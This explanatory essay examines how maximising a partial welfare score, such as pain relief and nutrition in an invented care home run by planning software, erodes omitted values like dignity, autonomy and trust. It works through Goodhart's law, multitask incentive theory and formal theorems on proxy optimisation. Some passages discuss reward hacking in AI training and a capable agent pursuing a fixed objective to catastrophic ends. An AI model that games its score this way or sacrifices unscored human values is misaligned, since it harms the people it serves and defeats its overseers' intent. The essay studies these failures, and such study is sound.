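# Scoring a planner on categories of suffering: what happens to dignity, autonomy and trust

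## What does it mean to judge a planner by categories of suffering?

A planner is any system that chooses actions or allocates resources to improve a stated score. It can be an institution such as a health service, a formula that a government uses to decide which drugs to buy, or an AI. Many planners are judged on how much suffering they prevent. Nobody can add up suffering directly, so overseers divide it into welfare categories, which are kinds of harm or benefit defined to be countable, such as days in severe pain. They calculate the score from one or more of these categories and use it to judge the planner.

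Such a score is a proxy, a stand-in for everything that matters. The true value of a situation is how good it is when everything that matters counts, whether or not anyone can write it all down. An omitted value is something that matters but the score leaves out. Dignity, autonomy and trust are the usual examples. Dignity is a person's standing as someone whom others may not degrade or treat as a mere object. Autonomy is a person's ability to direct their life by their own choices. Trust is willingness to depend on others without checking on them, in the belief that they will not take advantage.

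In an invented case, a residential home has sixty residents, most of them frail and many with dementia. Its owners have handed the daily running to software called the care planner, which draws up the staff rota, times the drug rounds within limits that a doctor has approved, and decides who sleeps where. Each week the owners score the planner by averaging two figures, one for pain relief and one for nutrition. Pain relief runs from 0, if every resident reports the worst pain imaginable, to 100, if every resident reports none. Nutrition is the percentage of residents who keep up their body weight.

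Both are sensible goals, and a home that did badly on either would be a bad home. But the average leaves out the residents' autonomy and their trust in the staff. Suppose the planner has twenty spare staff hours. It could use them to ask residents when they would like to get up, and to keep one carer with one resident long enough for the two to know each other. Or it could add a drug round and put more staff in the dining room at lunch. Only the second option raises the score, so the planner has no reason to use any hours on autonomy, even if it isn't hostile to it. Whether it would go further and reduce autonomy depends on conditions that can be stated mathematically.

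### How suffering becomes a number

The care planner's pain figure starts from the 0 to 10 pain scale, which is routine in hospitals. A nurse asks the patient to rate the pain, with 0 for no pain and 10 for the worst imaginable. The scale relies on the patient's own judgment, which is its great merit and also the source of its limits. One person's 6 may be another's 4. Averaging the ratings assumes that a fall from 8 to 6 is worth as much as a fall from 4 to 2, which may not be true. A resident with advanced dementia may be unable to answer, so staff estimate the number from grimacing, moaning or restlessness. The scale also measures only intensity. Two residents may both report a 2 because the same drug is working, even though one agreed to take it and staff hid it in the other's food.

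A health service has to compare pain with other harms, and a more comfortable life with a longer one. The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, exists for that purpose. One QALY is a year in full health, or two years at half of full health. NICE, the body that recommends which treatments the National Health Service should fund, relies on QALYs.

To calculate QALYs, researchers first have patients describe their own health on a questionnaire, the EQ-5D-5L, which has five headings (mobility, self-care, usual activities such as work or housework, pain or discomfort, anxiety or depression) and five possible answers under each, from no problems to extreme problems. Members of the general public judge how bad the various combinations of answers would be, as NICE's *The EQ-5D-5L* explains. The newest British weights, from Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan's *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), are based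 on 1,200 time trade-off interviews. An interviewer asks how many years in full health a person would accept in place of a longer spell, typically ten years, in a worse state. Someone who finds seven healthy years as good as ten years in the worse state has valued that state at 0.7. The interviews covered 102 states, and a statistical model extended the results to all 3,125 combinations. On this scale, full health is 1 and death is 0. The worst combination has a value of −0.57, according to OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, which means that the public rates it as worse than being dead.

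POST, the UK Parliament's science briefing office, works through the arithmetic for Helen, an imaginary 55-year-old woman. She has trouble walking, needs help to wash and dress, and lives with persistent pain and frequent anxiety. Her health state has a value of 0.61, and without treatment she will live three more years. A new treatment would raise that value to 0.97 and let her live five more years instead of three.

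- Without treatment: 0.61 × 3 years = 1.83 QALYs
- With treatment: 0.97 × 5 years = 4.85 QALYs
- Gain: 4.85 − 1.83 = 3.02 QALYs

Of that gain, 1.08 comes from greater comfort in the three years she would have lived anyway (0.36 × 3), and 1.94 from the two extra years (0.97 × 2). If the treatment cost £60,000 more than her present care, an invented figure, each QALY would cost about £19,900. That is below the £25,000 to £35,000 range NICE has applied since April 2026, so the treatment would count as good value.

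This number partly reflects Helen's independence, because one of the five headings is whether she can wash and dress herself. It doesn't reflect whether anyone asked her before washing her. It also doesn't reflect whether her doctors told her the truth about the treatment, unless she finds out they didn't and becomes anxious enough to tick a different box.

The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, measures health lost, whereas the QALY measures health gained. Global health agencies use it to add up the burden of a disease across a population. They add the years of life lost to early death to the years lived with a health problem, counting each year with a problem as a fraction between 0 (no loss) and 1 (as bad as death). Ten years with a condition weighted at 0.2 make two DALYs. For the Global Burden of Disease study, the main source of these figures, researchers described two imaginary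 people to members of the public in several countries and asked which was healthier. They asked about health because they wanted to measure loss of health, not loss of welfare in general. Poverty and humiliation therefore don't count towards a DALY unless they make someone ill.

Life-satisfaction points are a broader measure. A survey asks people how satisfied they are with their lives nowadays, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely), and a rise of one point for one person over one year is one wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY. Respondents decide for themselves what counts and how much. A care-home resident who resents having no say over her bedtime can answer 5 where she would have answered 7. Loss of autonomy can therefore lower the score, but only as far as she minds it and has not got used to it. A resident who has learned to expect little may still answer 7, and so may one who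 doesn't realise that the staff are deceiving her.

Both of the remaining measures rely on outsiders, because the sufferers often cannot answer for themselves. The Lancet Commission on Global Access to Palliative Care and Pain Relief, a group of health researchers who reported in 2017, wanted to know how much suffering goes unrelieved in places where nobody surveys the dying. It defined "serious health-related suffering" as suffering that comes with illness or injury, cannot be relieved without medical help, and impairs a person's physical, social or emotional functioning. Experts then estimated, for twenty conditions, how many patients have symptoms such as pain, breathlessness or depressed mood, and for how many days. The resulting total was more than 61 million people in 2015. The definition allows for social and emotional harm, but the count is based on symptoms, so a dying man is not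 counted merely because his relatives make every decision without consulting him.

The Welfare Footprint method estimates pain in animals, which cannot fill in questionnaires. Its developers have applied it mainly to farmed animals. It sorts pain, including distress such as fear and frustration, into four intensities: annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating. For each source of pain, such as a broken breastbone in a laying hen, researchers divide the episode into phases. They judge how likely each intensity is in each phase from behaviour, physiology and the effect of painkillers, then multiply that likelihood by the length of the phase and the number of animals affected. The result is a number of hours at each intensity, to which a painless early death adds nothing. The method does not combine the four numbers into one total, so whoever uses it must still decide how many hours of annoying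 pain equal one hour of excruciating pain.

### The case for counting

Despite these gaps, a partial count is often worth making because the alternative is no assessment at all, rather than a fuller one. Before the Lancet Commission, health ministries had statistics on causes of death but very little information on how much people suffered as they died. The Commission compared its estimate of need with the supply of medicine and found a shortage that death registers would not have shown. Morphine is cheap, but of the roughly 300 tonnes of morphine and equivalent drugs distributed worldwide each year, about a tenth of a tonne went to low-income countries.

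*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* similarly argues that AI policymakers have largely overlooked intense suffering on a large scale. It attributes this to values more than engineering, and warns that an AI that faithfully followed present norms could entrench their blind spots. Its scenarios include AI that makes factory farming more efficient, AI systems that themselves suffer, and AI that optimises "non-suffering metrics" and so neglects or causes suffering. The last scenario reverses the care planner's situation, because a planner scored on output or profit leaves out suffering. The paper's remedies include assessing how AI systems affect suffering, which requires some kind of measure. The scenarios are possibilities, not findings, and they support including suffering in the score, which is a weaker claim than that the score should measure only suffering. The paper also lists workplace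 surveillance that erodes autonomy, so concern for suffering need not conflict with concern for autonomy.

Counting also allows comparison. Any planner with a fixed budget compares treatments, openly or not, because money spent on one can't be spent on another. POST notes that some researchers warn that a health service that pays too much per QALY may lose more health elsewhere than it gains. Without a common unit, that concern is hard to state, let alone check, and the patients with the best-organised advocates are likely to do well.

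A count also makes the planner answerable, as the recent change in the British QALY weights illustrates. Because NICE's formula is explicit, economists at the University of Sheffield could recalculate 39 of its past decisions with the new weights. ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026) reports that the QALY gain rose by an average of 12.5% for cancer drugs and fell by 37.5% for treatments of other conditions that improve quality of life without extending it. NICE says this is partly because people in the new interviews were less willing to give up years of life to avoid poor health. The gain fell for treatments of migraine, ulcerative colitis and eczema, among others, and the purpose of those treatments is to relieve suffering.

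NICE acknowledged in its *Equality and health inequality impact assessment (EHIA)* (2026) that the change would probably put some disabled people at a disproportionate disadvantage, and noted that the sample was small. It still confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt the new weights, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, a page from the ABPI, the British drug industry's trade body. The decision may be wrong, but a patient group that wants to fight it knows which number to challenge and how much it changed. A committee's unspoken sense of who most needs help could be just as lopsided, but nobody could check it by rerunning it on 39 old cases.

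### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

A count is safer when people use it only for information than when money, jobs or a planner's next move depends on it. Two social scientists made this point independently in the 1970s, while writing about different problems.

Central banks began to steer inflation by setting targets for the money supply, and each chose the measure of money that had so far tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures chosen as targets. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, drew the general lesson at a conference in Sydney that July, in a paper that the Reserve Bank of Australia lists as the first reference to Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the law as "any observed statistical regularity will tend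 to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, illustrates the law with wedding rings. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June and, less reliably, births a year or so later. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would be disappointed, because couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying.

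The most quoted version is shorter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. Strathern was restating the law after the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, as McIntyre (2000) records. Her sentence makes a stronger claim than the original, because it covers every measure without qualification, while Goodhart wrote that statistical relationships "tend to" collapse. The original did not rest on any theory. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted by a central-banking blog, Goodhart remembers it as "a humorous, throwaway line" with some limited observation behind it.

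Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, argued that the more "any quantitative social indicator" is used to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. This is known as Campbell's law. In one of Campbell's cases, managers at an employment office rated staff by the number of cases they handled, and the staff held quick, useless interviews. When managers rated them by the number of people they placed in jobs, they concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to the test.

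Campbell also compared voting and census figures from Chicago. Officials guarded the vote count with elaborate precautions and the census with hardly any, yet people trusted the census and doubted the vote. Campbell thought this was because votes decided jobs, money and power, while few decisions had so far depended on the census. His evidence is mostly anecdotal, as he acknowledged. It shows that this kind of corruption happens, but not how often or how severely.

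Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, distinguishes roughly between Campbell's law, which describes people exploiting a measure, and Goodhart's law, which describes an inference that fails when the rules change. The care planner could run into both problems. Before anyone scored pain, low pain may well have been a sign of a good home, because carers who noticed pain also listened. A planner that targets pain directly can lower it without the carers listening, and then a low figure no longer indicates a good home. This is Goodhart's problem, and it can arise even when the records are honest. Campbell's problem begins when a carer whose job depends on the weekly figure records a pain score of three after a resident reports five.

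### A category measured badly and a value left out

Complaints about a score often confuse two faults that need different repairs. The care planner's nutrition figure depends on body weight, and a resident who retains fluid can hold her weight while she is badly undernourished. The pain figure is unreliable for residents who cannot speak. In both cases the owners chose the right thing to score but are measuring it badly, and a better instrument would help. NICE's new weights are a repair of this sort. Cooper explains in *Better data for better decisions* that the old weights rested on interviews from the early 1990s and on a questionnaire with three possible answers under each heading instead of five.

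Measuring pain and nutrition more accurately would not make the owners' score reflect the residents' autonomy. The score is S = (P + N)/2, where P is pain relief and N is nutrition. The true value of life in the home also depends on autonomy (A) and trust (T). An error in reading P makes S wrong, and a more accurate reading reduces that error. But if A or T changes while P and N stay the same, S does not change, however exact the readings are. Manheim gives the example of a school judged half on reading and half on arithmetic, where science, art and physical education count for nothing even if the two tests are excellent. To tell whether a complaint is about inaccurate readings or a missing category, it helps to imagine that every figure already in the score is perfectly accurate and ask whether the complaint would still stand.

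An omitted value may still be measurable. Researchers have built questionnaires that cover autonomy and relationships, and the owners of the home could have used one. They may have left it out because of cost, or because nobody thought of it. The line between the two faults also blurs where one good affects another. If residents who distrust the staff refuse their tablets, their pain increases and the score falls, so the score reflects some of the lost trust. With the QALY questionnaire, distrust would show up as anxiety. But these measures capture only the part of the loss that turns into countable suffering. If the staff deceive a resident who stays comfortable, well fed and content, no figure changes, and philosophers disagree about whether she has lost anything.

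## Why does maximising a partial score drive down what it leaves out?

A planner with no reason to protect autonomy will often reduce it. One explanation comes from economics and another from early writing on AI.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers whose jobs have several parts, only some of which an employer can measure. One example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression. Economists at the time usually modelled a worker with a single task, so pay could affect only how hard he worked. With two tasks, pay also affects how he divides his attention, because when one task earns a bonus, he loses potential bonus pay for every hour he spends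 on the other.

Their model of a building contractor gives an extreme result: the best contract pays no bonus for finishing on time, even though the homeowner wants the work done on time and can measure whether it is. She also wants courtesy, attention to detail and good advice, which she can't measure, and without any of these the job is worth nothing to her. Up to some number of hours, the contractor is content to work for a flat fee, and since he gains nothing by splitting those hours one way or another, he splits them as she asks. If she adds a bonus for finishing on time, only the hours he spends on speed earn him extra, so he spends every hour on speed and the job becomes worthless to her.

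*Value is Fragile* (2009), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, makes the more sweeping claim that losing a single human value can ruin a future that keeps all the others. Yudkowsky imagines a mind with almost every human value but no dislike of boredom. It finds the single best experience and replays it forever. Another mind seeks the feelings of making a discovery, finding a lover and helping a friend, but doesn't care whether any of these things has happened, so it ends up with only the feelings. Yudkowsky doesn't think every value is this critical, only that more than one is. The essay mostly asserts the claim and refers readers to a long series of earlier posts for the argument.

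If the parts of a good life add up, losing one removes only that part's value, but if they multiply, a zero for any part makes the total zero. In the homeowner example, courtesy and care multiply the value of the building job, and in Yudkowsky's example of the two minds, novelty seems to multiply the value of the future. The case against partial scores is easy to make if values multiply, so it is more informative to see how much of it still holds when they only add.

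### The model and Theorem 1

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, put the argument into a model that covers both possibilities. It describes the state of the world as a list of attributes, each of them a number, with higher numbers better. It has four other ingredients:

- Each attribute has a lower bound, below which it can't fall.
- A resource constraint limits how high the attributes can go together. Raising any one of them always uses up some of the resource.
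- True value depends on all the attributes and rises with each.
- The proxy, or score, depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those.

The planner starts from some initial state, moves through possible states, and in the end brings the score as high as the constraint allows. The model assumes nothing else about its route.

By Theorem 1, if the planner settles in some final state, every attribute the score omits is at its lower bound there. To see why, suppose the planner has settled and the residents still have more than the minimum autonomy. Reducing their autonomy slightly would free some of the resource without changing the score, which doesn't depend on autonomy. Using that resource for pain relief would then raise the score. So the planner had not reached the highest possible score, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled.

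In the care home the resource is mostly staff time. A carer who buttons a resident's cardigan, rather than waiting while she does it herself, has more time to hand out tablets. If everyone gets up at half past six, the drug round runs faster. If carers go wherever they are needed that hour, more residents get help at lunch, but residents don't get to know their carers. Each of these changes trades autonomy or trust for pain relief or nutrition.

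The proof doesn't depend on how much the omitted attribute matters. The planner keeps giving up the residents' autonomy for more pain relief until no autonomy is left, even when the gains have become trivial. But the theorem doesn't show that the final state is bad, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that it may even be the best one available. If autonomy were worth very little, a home would be right to spend everything on pain relief and food.

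### The care planner with four attributes

The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being, but they include only the first two in the score. True value is the sum of all four values, whose squares can total at most 100.

The same arithmetic fits the care home, with P, N, A and T as before but now on an invented scale where none can fall below 0:

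- True value = P + N + A + T
- Constraint: P² + N² + A² + T² ≤ 100
- Score = (P + N) / 2

Because the levels are squared, each further point uses more of the resource than the one before. Raising pain relief from 3 to 4 uses 7 units (16 − 9), and raising it from 6 to 7 uses 13 (49 − 36).

Suppose the home starts at 3 for pain relief and nutrition and 6 for autonomy and trust. Residents have a good deal of say and trust the staff, but many are in pain or losing weight. True value is 18. One route to the highest score runs like this:

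| Stage | Pain relief | Nutrition | Autonomy | Trust | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Highest true value | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Later | 6.5 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 6.5 | 18.6 |
| Nearly finished | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 7.07 | 14.1 |

The score rises at every stage, and true value rises with it at first. The starting state uses only 90 of the 100 units, so the planner can raise pain relief and nutrition to about 3.7 each without lowering anything else. After that it has to trade, and the early trades are good ones. Autonomy is at 6 and takes many units to maintain, while pain relief is low and takes few to raise, so a small cut in autonomy allows a rise in pain relief more than one and a half times as large. When all four attributes reach 5, the exchange is one for one. When pain relief is at 7 and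 autonomy at 1, the rise in pain relief is only a seventh of the cut in autonomy.

A planner judged on true value would stop at 5. The care planner continues past that point because its score includes the gains from each trade but not the losses. True value drops below its starting level once the score passes about 6.7. The last stage in the table raises the score by 0.07 and lowers true value by 1.9.

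Suppose instead that the home starts out worse, with pain relief and nutrition at 1 and autonomy and trust at 6 as before, for a true value of 14. The planner ends in the same final state, worth 14.1, so the residents are very slightly better off than at the start. Where people are hungry and in severe pain, even a planner that maximises only pain relief and nutrition may do no net harm. It still misses most of the improvement it could have achieved, since its route can pass through the state worth 20.

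### Theorem 2 and the compactness condition

The two starting points show that Theorem 1 alone doesn't determine whether maximising a partial score does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell wanted to know when harm is certain and how bad it can get. In their Theorem 2, the answer depends on a mathematical condition called compactness.

The condition concerns the set of states that the resource constraint allows and that are worth at least a chosen level of true value, ignoring the lower bounds for now. For every choice of level, this set must be compact, meaning that it includes its own edges and fits inside a box of finite size. Roughly, going far enough in any direction must either exhaust the resources or lead to a state worth less than the chosen level.

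If the condition holds, maximising any partial score will eventually bring true value down to or below any given level, however bad, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, a planner could maximise at least one partial score without true value settling below a certain point.

The first half of the proof builds on Theorem 1. Among all the states with a true value of at least, say, 10, one has the highest score. Compactness guarantees this; without it, the score might have no maximum among those states. From that state, lowering an omitted attribute a little further frees resources that can be used to raise a scored one. The score is then higher than in any state worth 10 or more, so the new state must be worth less than 10. This step is impossible only if the omitted attribute is already at a lower bound.

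The care-home formula can't illustrate the theorem, because squaring makes an autonomy of −6 use as much of the resource as an autonomy of 6. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example that can, with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and only happiness counts towards the score. If beauty can't fall below 0, the planner ends with happiness at 4.25, beauty at 0 and a true value of 4.25. If beauty can fall to −10, happiness rises to 4.32 and true value falls to about −5.7. If beauty can fall to −100, happiness is still 4.32 to two decimal places and true value is about −95.7. The planner has then given up 100 units of beauty for about 0.07 units of happiness.

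Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions that guarantee compactness. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the true value gained from spending a little more of the resource on it. Compactness follows if sensitivity never increases as the attribute rises and eventually shrinks towards zero, if value and resource use both add up across attributes, and if raising an attribute always takes more than a negligible amount of the resource. Shrinking sensitivity is a form of diminishing returns, which are common. For example, the twentieth extra hour of a dietitian's time usually does less good than the first.

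### Neth's objections and two better conditions

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but thinks compactness is the wrong condition, for two reasons. The first is that compactness doesn't guarantee harm, which depends on how low the omitted attributes can fall. Compactness holds in the example of happiness and beauty. But if both attributes start at 2 and neither can fall below 0, true value rises from 4 to 4.25 as the planner maximises happiness, because the lower bound limits the loss of beauty. Likewise, in the care home, if something outside the planner's control kept autonomy and trust from falling below 3, the planner would end with pain relief and nutrition at 6.4 each and a true value of 18.8, up from the original 18.

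The compactness condition also excludes any true value that can't fall below some floor. If we choose a level below that floor, every state the constraint allows is worth at least that much. Those states extend downward without limit, because lowering an attribute always saves resources, so the set isn't compact. Yet a floor doesn't make partial scores safe. Neth takes the same example of happiness and beauty and squeezes true value into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve. This preserves the ranking of states, so the best one still has happiness and beauty at about 3.32 each. A planner that maximises happiness still ends in the corner with no beauty, even though the compactness condition no longer holds.

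Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in every possible state with the highest true value, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound. Maximising the score puts all the omitted attributes at their lower bounds, so under Minimal Balance it can't lead to the best state. The care home satisfies this condition from either starting point, because its best state has autonomy and trust at 5.

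That conclusion shows only that the planner falls short of the best possible world, which is no great failing. Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute starts above its lower bound, and that every possible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than the starting state. Together with Theorem 1, it guarantees that maximising the score eventually makes things worse than they were at the start.

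To test this on the care home, we set autonomy to 0 and give the other three attributes the best values the constraint allows. These are about 5.8 each, a total of 17.3. The first home started at 18, so it satisfies Actual Balance, and we could have predicted its loss without working out where the planner would end up. The second home started at 14, so it fails the condition, and it gained slightly.

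Actual Balance guarantees harm, but a home that fails the condition can still be harmed. Suppose pain relief and nutrition start at 2 and autonomy and trust at 6, for a true value of 16. That is below 17.3, so Actual Balance fails, but the planner still lowers the true value to 14.1. This happens because the test sets only one omitted attribute to zero, while the planner sets both to zero.

Whether Actual Balance holds in real life is an empirical question. Neth defends it by saying that the world is already somewhat well-rounded and that there is usually some reason for the way things are. This is plausible for a decent care home, but much less so for a ward where patients die without morphine. A planner that only relieved pain might greatly improve such a ward.

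The answer also depends on how the four goods combine. If they multiply, as in Yudkowsky's examples, any state without autonomy is worth nothing. In that case, every home that starts with some of each good satisfies Actual Balance, including the one with severe pain and hunger. Anyone who defends a pure suffering score in such a home therefore has to believe that relief from pain is still worth a lot to people who have no say in their lives and trust nobody around them.

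Neth's conditions have another advantage for goods like dignity, which many people doubt can be measured on a scale. Compactness depends on the numbers assigned to true value, while Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, which may have gaps. Minimal Balance requires even less, just some idea of which states are best.

Measuring the size of the loss, by contrast, requires numbers. Neth defines ideal proxy loss as the highest possible true value minus the true value of the state that maximises the score. In the care home it is 20 − 14.1, or 5.9. Actual proxy loss is the true value of the starting state minus that of the final state, which is 3.9 for the first home and −0.1 for the second. If finding out about autonomy and trust, and then pursuing all four goods properly, would use up less true value than the ideal proxy loss of 5.9 points, the owners should do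 that instead of maximising the partial score.

### What the model assumes

All these results depend on scarcity. Once the spare resources are gone, the planner can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Real planners sometimes find methods that use fewer resources. If such methods doubled the care planner's limit from 100 to 200, it would end with pain relief and nutrition at 10 each, and autonomy and trust still at 0. True value would be 20, above the original 18. So a planner that becomes efficient enough can reduce everything its score omits to zero and still leave people better off by this measure, though the same resources could have produced a true value of 28.3.

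The resource also has to run out before the score reaches its maximum. In the model, more of the resource can always raise the score, but a real pain score stops at "no pain". A planner that had reached full marks for pain and nutrition with staff hours left over would have no reason to take away autonomy or to protect it.

The planner in the model has full control: only its decisions change the world. In a care home, doctors, inspectors, relatives and staff who don't always follow the rota also affect what happens, and any of them may stop autonomy from reaching its minimum. Neth accepts this but thinks it unwise to rely on such interference always working in our favour. A home becomes more like the model as its owners hand over more of its daily running to the planner.

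The theorems describe the long run but don't specify how long that is. If a planner improves the home slowly, its owners may replace it while the score and true value are still rising together. Optimisation pressure matters because a planner that searches harder and more widely reaches the bad trades sooner. But the model gives no way to tell from the score alone whether true value in a particular home is still rising with it.

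The model also leaves out uncertainty by assuming the planner is never wrong about what its actions will do. As a partial fix, Neth suggests treating each attribute as the amount expected on average. The theorems still hold, but true value can then no longer depend on whether the attributes go up and down together.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use a different model, in which the agent has to learn about its environment and true value always lies between −1 and 1. They show that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes does worse than an agent that knows nothing. To avoid this, its designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. For example, an untrained robot falls over and lies there, useless but harmless, while a superintelligent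 robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the whole world to suit it. The result supports Neth's view that a floor under true value is little protection. However, the conditions already assume much of the conclusion, because one of them is that pursuing an arbitrary goal well leads to far worse results than doing nothing.

### Omitted values that still carry some weight

So far the planner has given autonomy and trust no weight. Human workers are rarely so single-minded, and trained AI systems may not be either. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the multitask model to AI training. In their model, the evaluation drives a share λ (lambda) of an AI's behaviour, and what its designers really want drives the rest. If the evaluation leaves out an aspect of quality, the AI gives that aspect only a fraction 1 − λ of its proper weight.

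Wang and Huang prove that aspects left out of the score never get more effort than they should, and that they get too little under fairly ordinary assumptions. But the AI will always put some effort into a neglected aspect if the first small effort there achieves a great deal.

One version of their model has the same constraint as the care home. Suppose the evaluation weighs pain relief and nutrition correctly and λ is one half, so that autonomy and trust get half their proper weight. The planner ends with pain relief and nutrition at 6.3 each and autonomy and trust at 3.2 each. True value is 19, up from 18 at the start. If λ is 0.9, autonomy and trust get a tenth of their proper weight and fall to 0.7 each, and true value falls to 15.5. True value matches the first home's starting 18 when autonomy and trust get about 35% of their proper weight, so giving them even a modest weight prevents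 most of the damage.

Including everything in the score is not enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies scores that rise with every attribute people care about but weigh them wrongly. By the same sum, if the owners scored all four goods but gave pain relief and nutrition three times the weight of the other two, the planner would end at a true value of 17.9, just below where the first home began.

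Much worse mistakes are possible. Cross and colleagues prove that for any state in which no attribute can rise unless another falls, some score rises with every attribute and is highest in exactly that state. One such state of the care home has pain relief at 10 and everything else at 0. Its true value is 10, well below the 14.1 that came from leaving out autonomy and trust. Only a very peculiar score would be highest there, and Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown that such scores exist, not that they are likely. But omitting a value is the extreme case of giving it too little weight, and a planner can do harm well short of that extreme.

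### When an omitted value and the score rise together

Sometimes raising the score also raises what it leaves out. Economists call two tasks complements if effort on one makes further effort on the other easier, and substitutes if it makes it harder, as *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains. The building contractor's two tasks were perfect substitutes, which is why even a small bonus did so much damage.

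Holmstrom and Milgrom give a formula for the best bonus when an employer can measure one task and not the other. Its size and sign depend on this quantity:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much the cost of further effort on one task rises with effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of further effort on the unmeasured task rises as the worker does more of it. If the tasks are substitutes, C₁₂ is positive and the best bonus shrinks, possibly to zero or below. If they are complements, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus grows. For example, a carer who sits down with a resident to ask where it hurts may also learn when she likes to get up, and she may come to trust him. Where carers learn about pain this way, a home's owners can reward pain relief and get more trust as well.

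Maximising a score may produce some of the goods it leaves out as by-products. A commenter on the forum post *On the fragility of values* pointed out that nobody is trying to maximise carbon dioxide, yet the modern world produces a great deal of it. Theorem 1 doesn't apply to goods produced this way, because it assumes that lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources for the score. If pain relief depends on trust, lowering trust may free nothing useful.

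A past correlation between low pain and high trust is weaker evidence of safety than this kind of dependence. Goodhart's law is a warning that such correlations may not last, and Neth points out that Theorem 1 helps to explain why. If the planner can achieve low pain without spending resources on trust, it will, and low pain will no longer indicate high trust.

Even when a scored good really does depend on an omitted one, the dependence protects only part of the omitted good. Suppose the care home is as before, except that residents refuse tablets from staff they distrust, so pain relief can never be more than 4 points above trust. The planner now ends with pain relief at 5.9, nutrition at 7.8, trust at 1.9 and autonomy at 0, for a true value of 15.7. Some trust survives because pain relief depends on it, but well under half the 5 points it has in the best state, and autonomy gets no protection.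 If the planner then finds that staff can crush the tablets into the residents' porridge without telling them, pain relief no longer depends on trust, and trust falls to 0 as well.

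## How can a suffering score improve when people are no better off?

When staff hide tablets in the porridge, the residents lose trust and autonomy, but their pain does ease. Theorem 1 also assumes the gains are real and describes what a planner gives up for them. But a pain figure can improve while the residents hurt as much as before. In some stranger cases, the figure is accurate but its improvement benefits nobody.

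### The four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the ways a measure can part from its goal into four variants of Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart comes from measurement error. A reading is the true value plus some noise, so choosing the option with the highest reading partly selects for lucky noise. Suppose the care planner tries 20 timetables for the drug round, a week each, and keeps the one with the best pain-relief figure. True pain relief under these timetables averages 60, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 5. Residents have good and bad weeks, which add noise with the same standard deviation. If true pain relief and noise both follow a bell curve, the winning timetable will on average score 73.2 but deliver true pain relief of 66.6, so half of its apparent improvement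 over 60 is luck. With 1,000 timetables, the winner would on average score 82.9 and deliver 71.5.

The residents still benefit, though less than the owners think. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes this as probably the easiest variant to overcome, because standard statistics can correct for luck. The owners would halve every gain above 60. That corrects their expectations, but it doesn't change which timetable scores highest if all the readings are equally noisy. Longer trials would help the planner choose a better timetable.

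This example is fairly harmless because its errors follow a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the error, meaning how common very large errors are. Suppose one timetable in a hundred, regardless of its quality, triggers a software fault that records every resident as free of pain. The chance that at least one timetable has the fault is 18% among 20 timetables, and it is almost certain among 1,000. The planner will choose a faulty timetable if there is one, and on average that timetable delivers 60, no better than a random pick. If the fault occurs mainly when residents are too drowsy to answer,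 the choice may be worse than random.

Large errors matter less if the options' real benefits also differ enormously, because a very high score may then reflect a real success. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes the earlier results as depending on how likely extreme errors are compared with extreme values of the goal.

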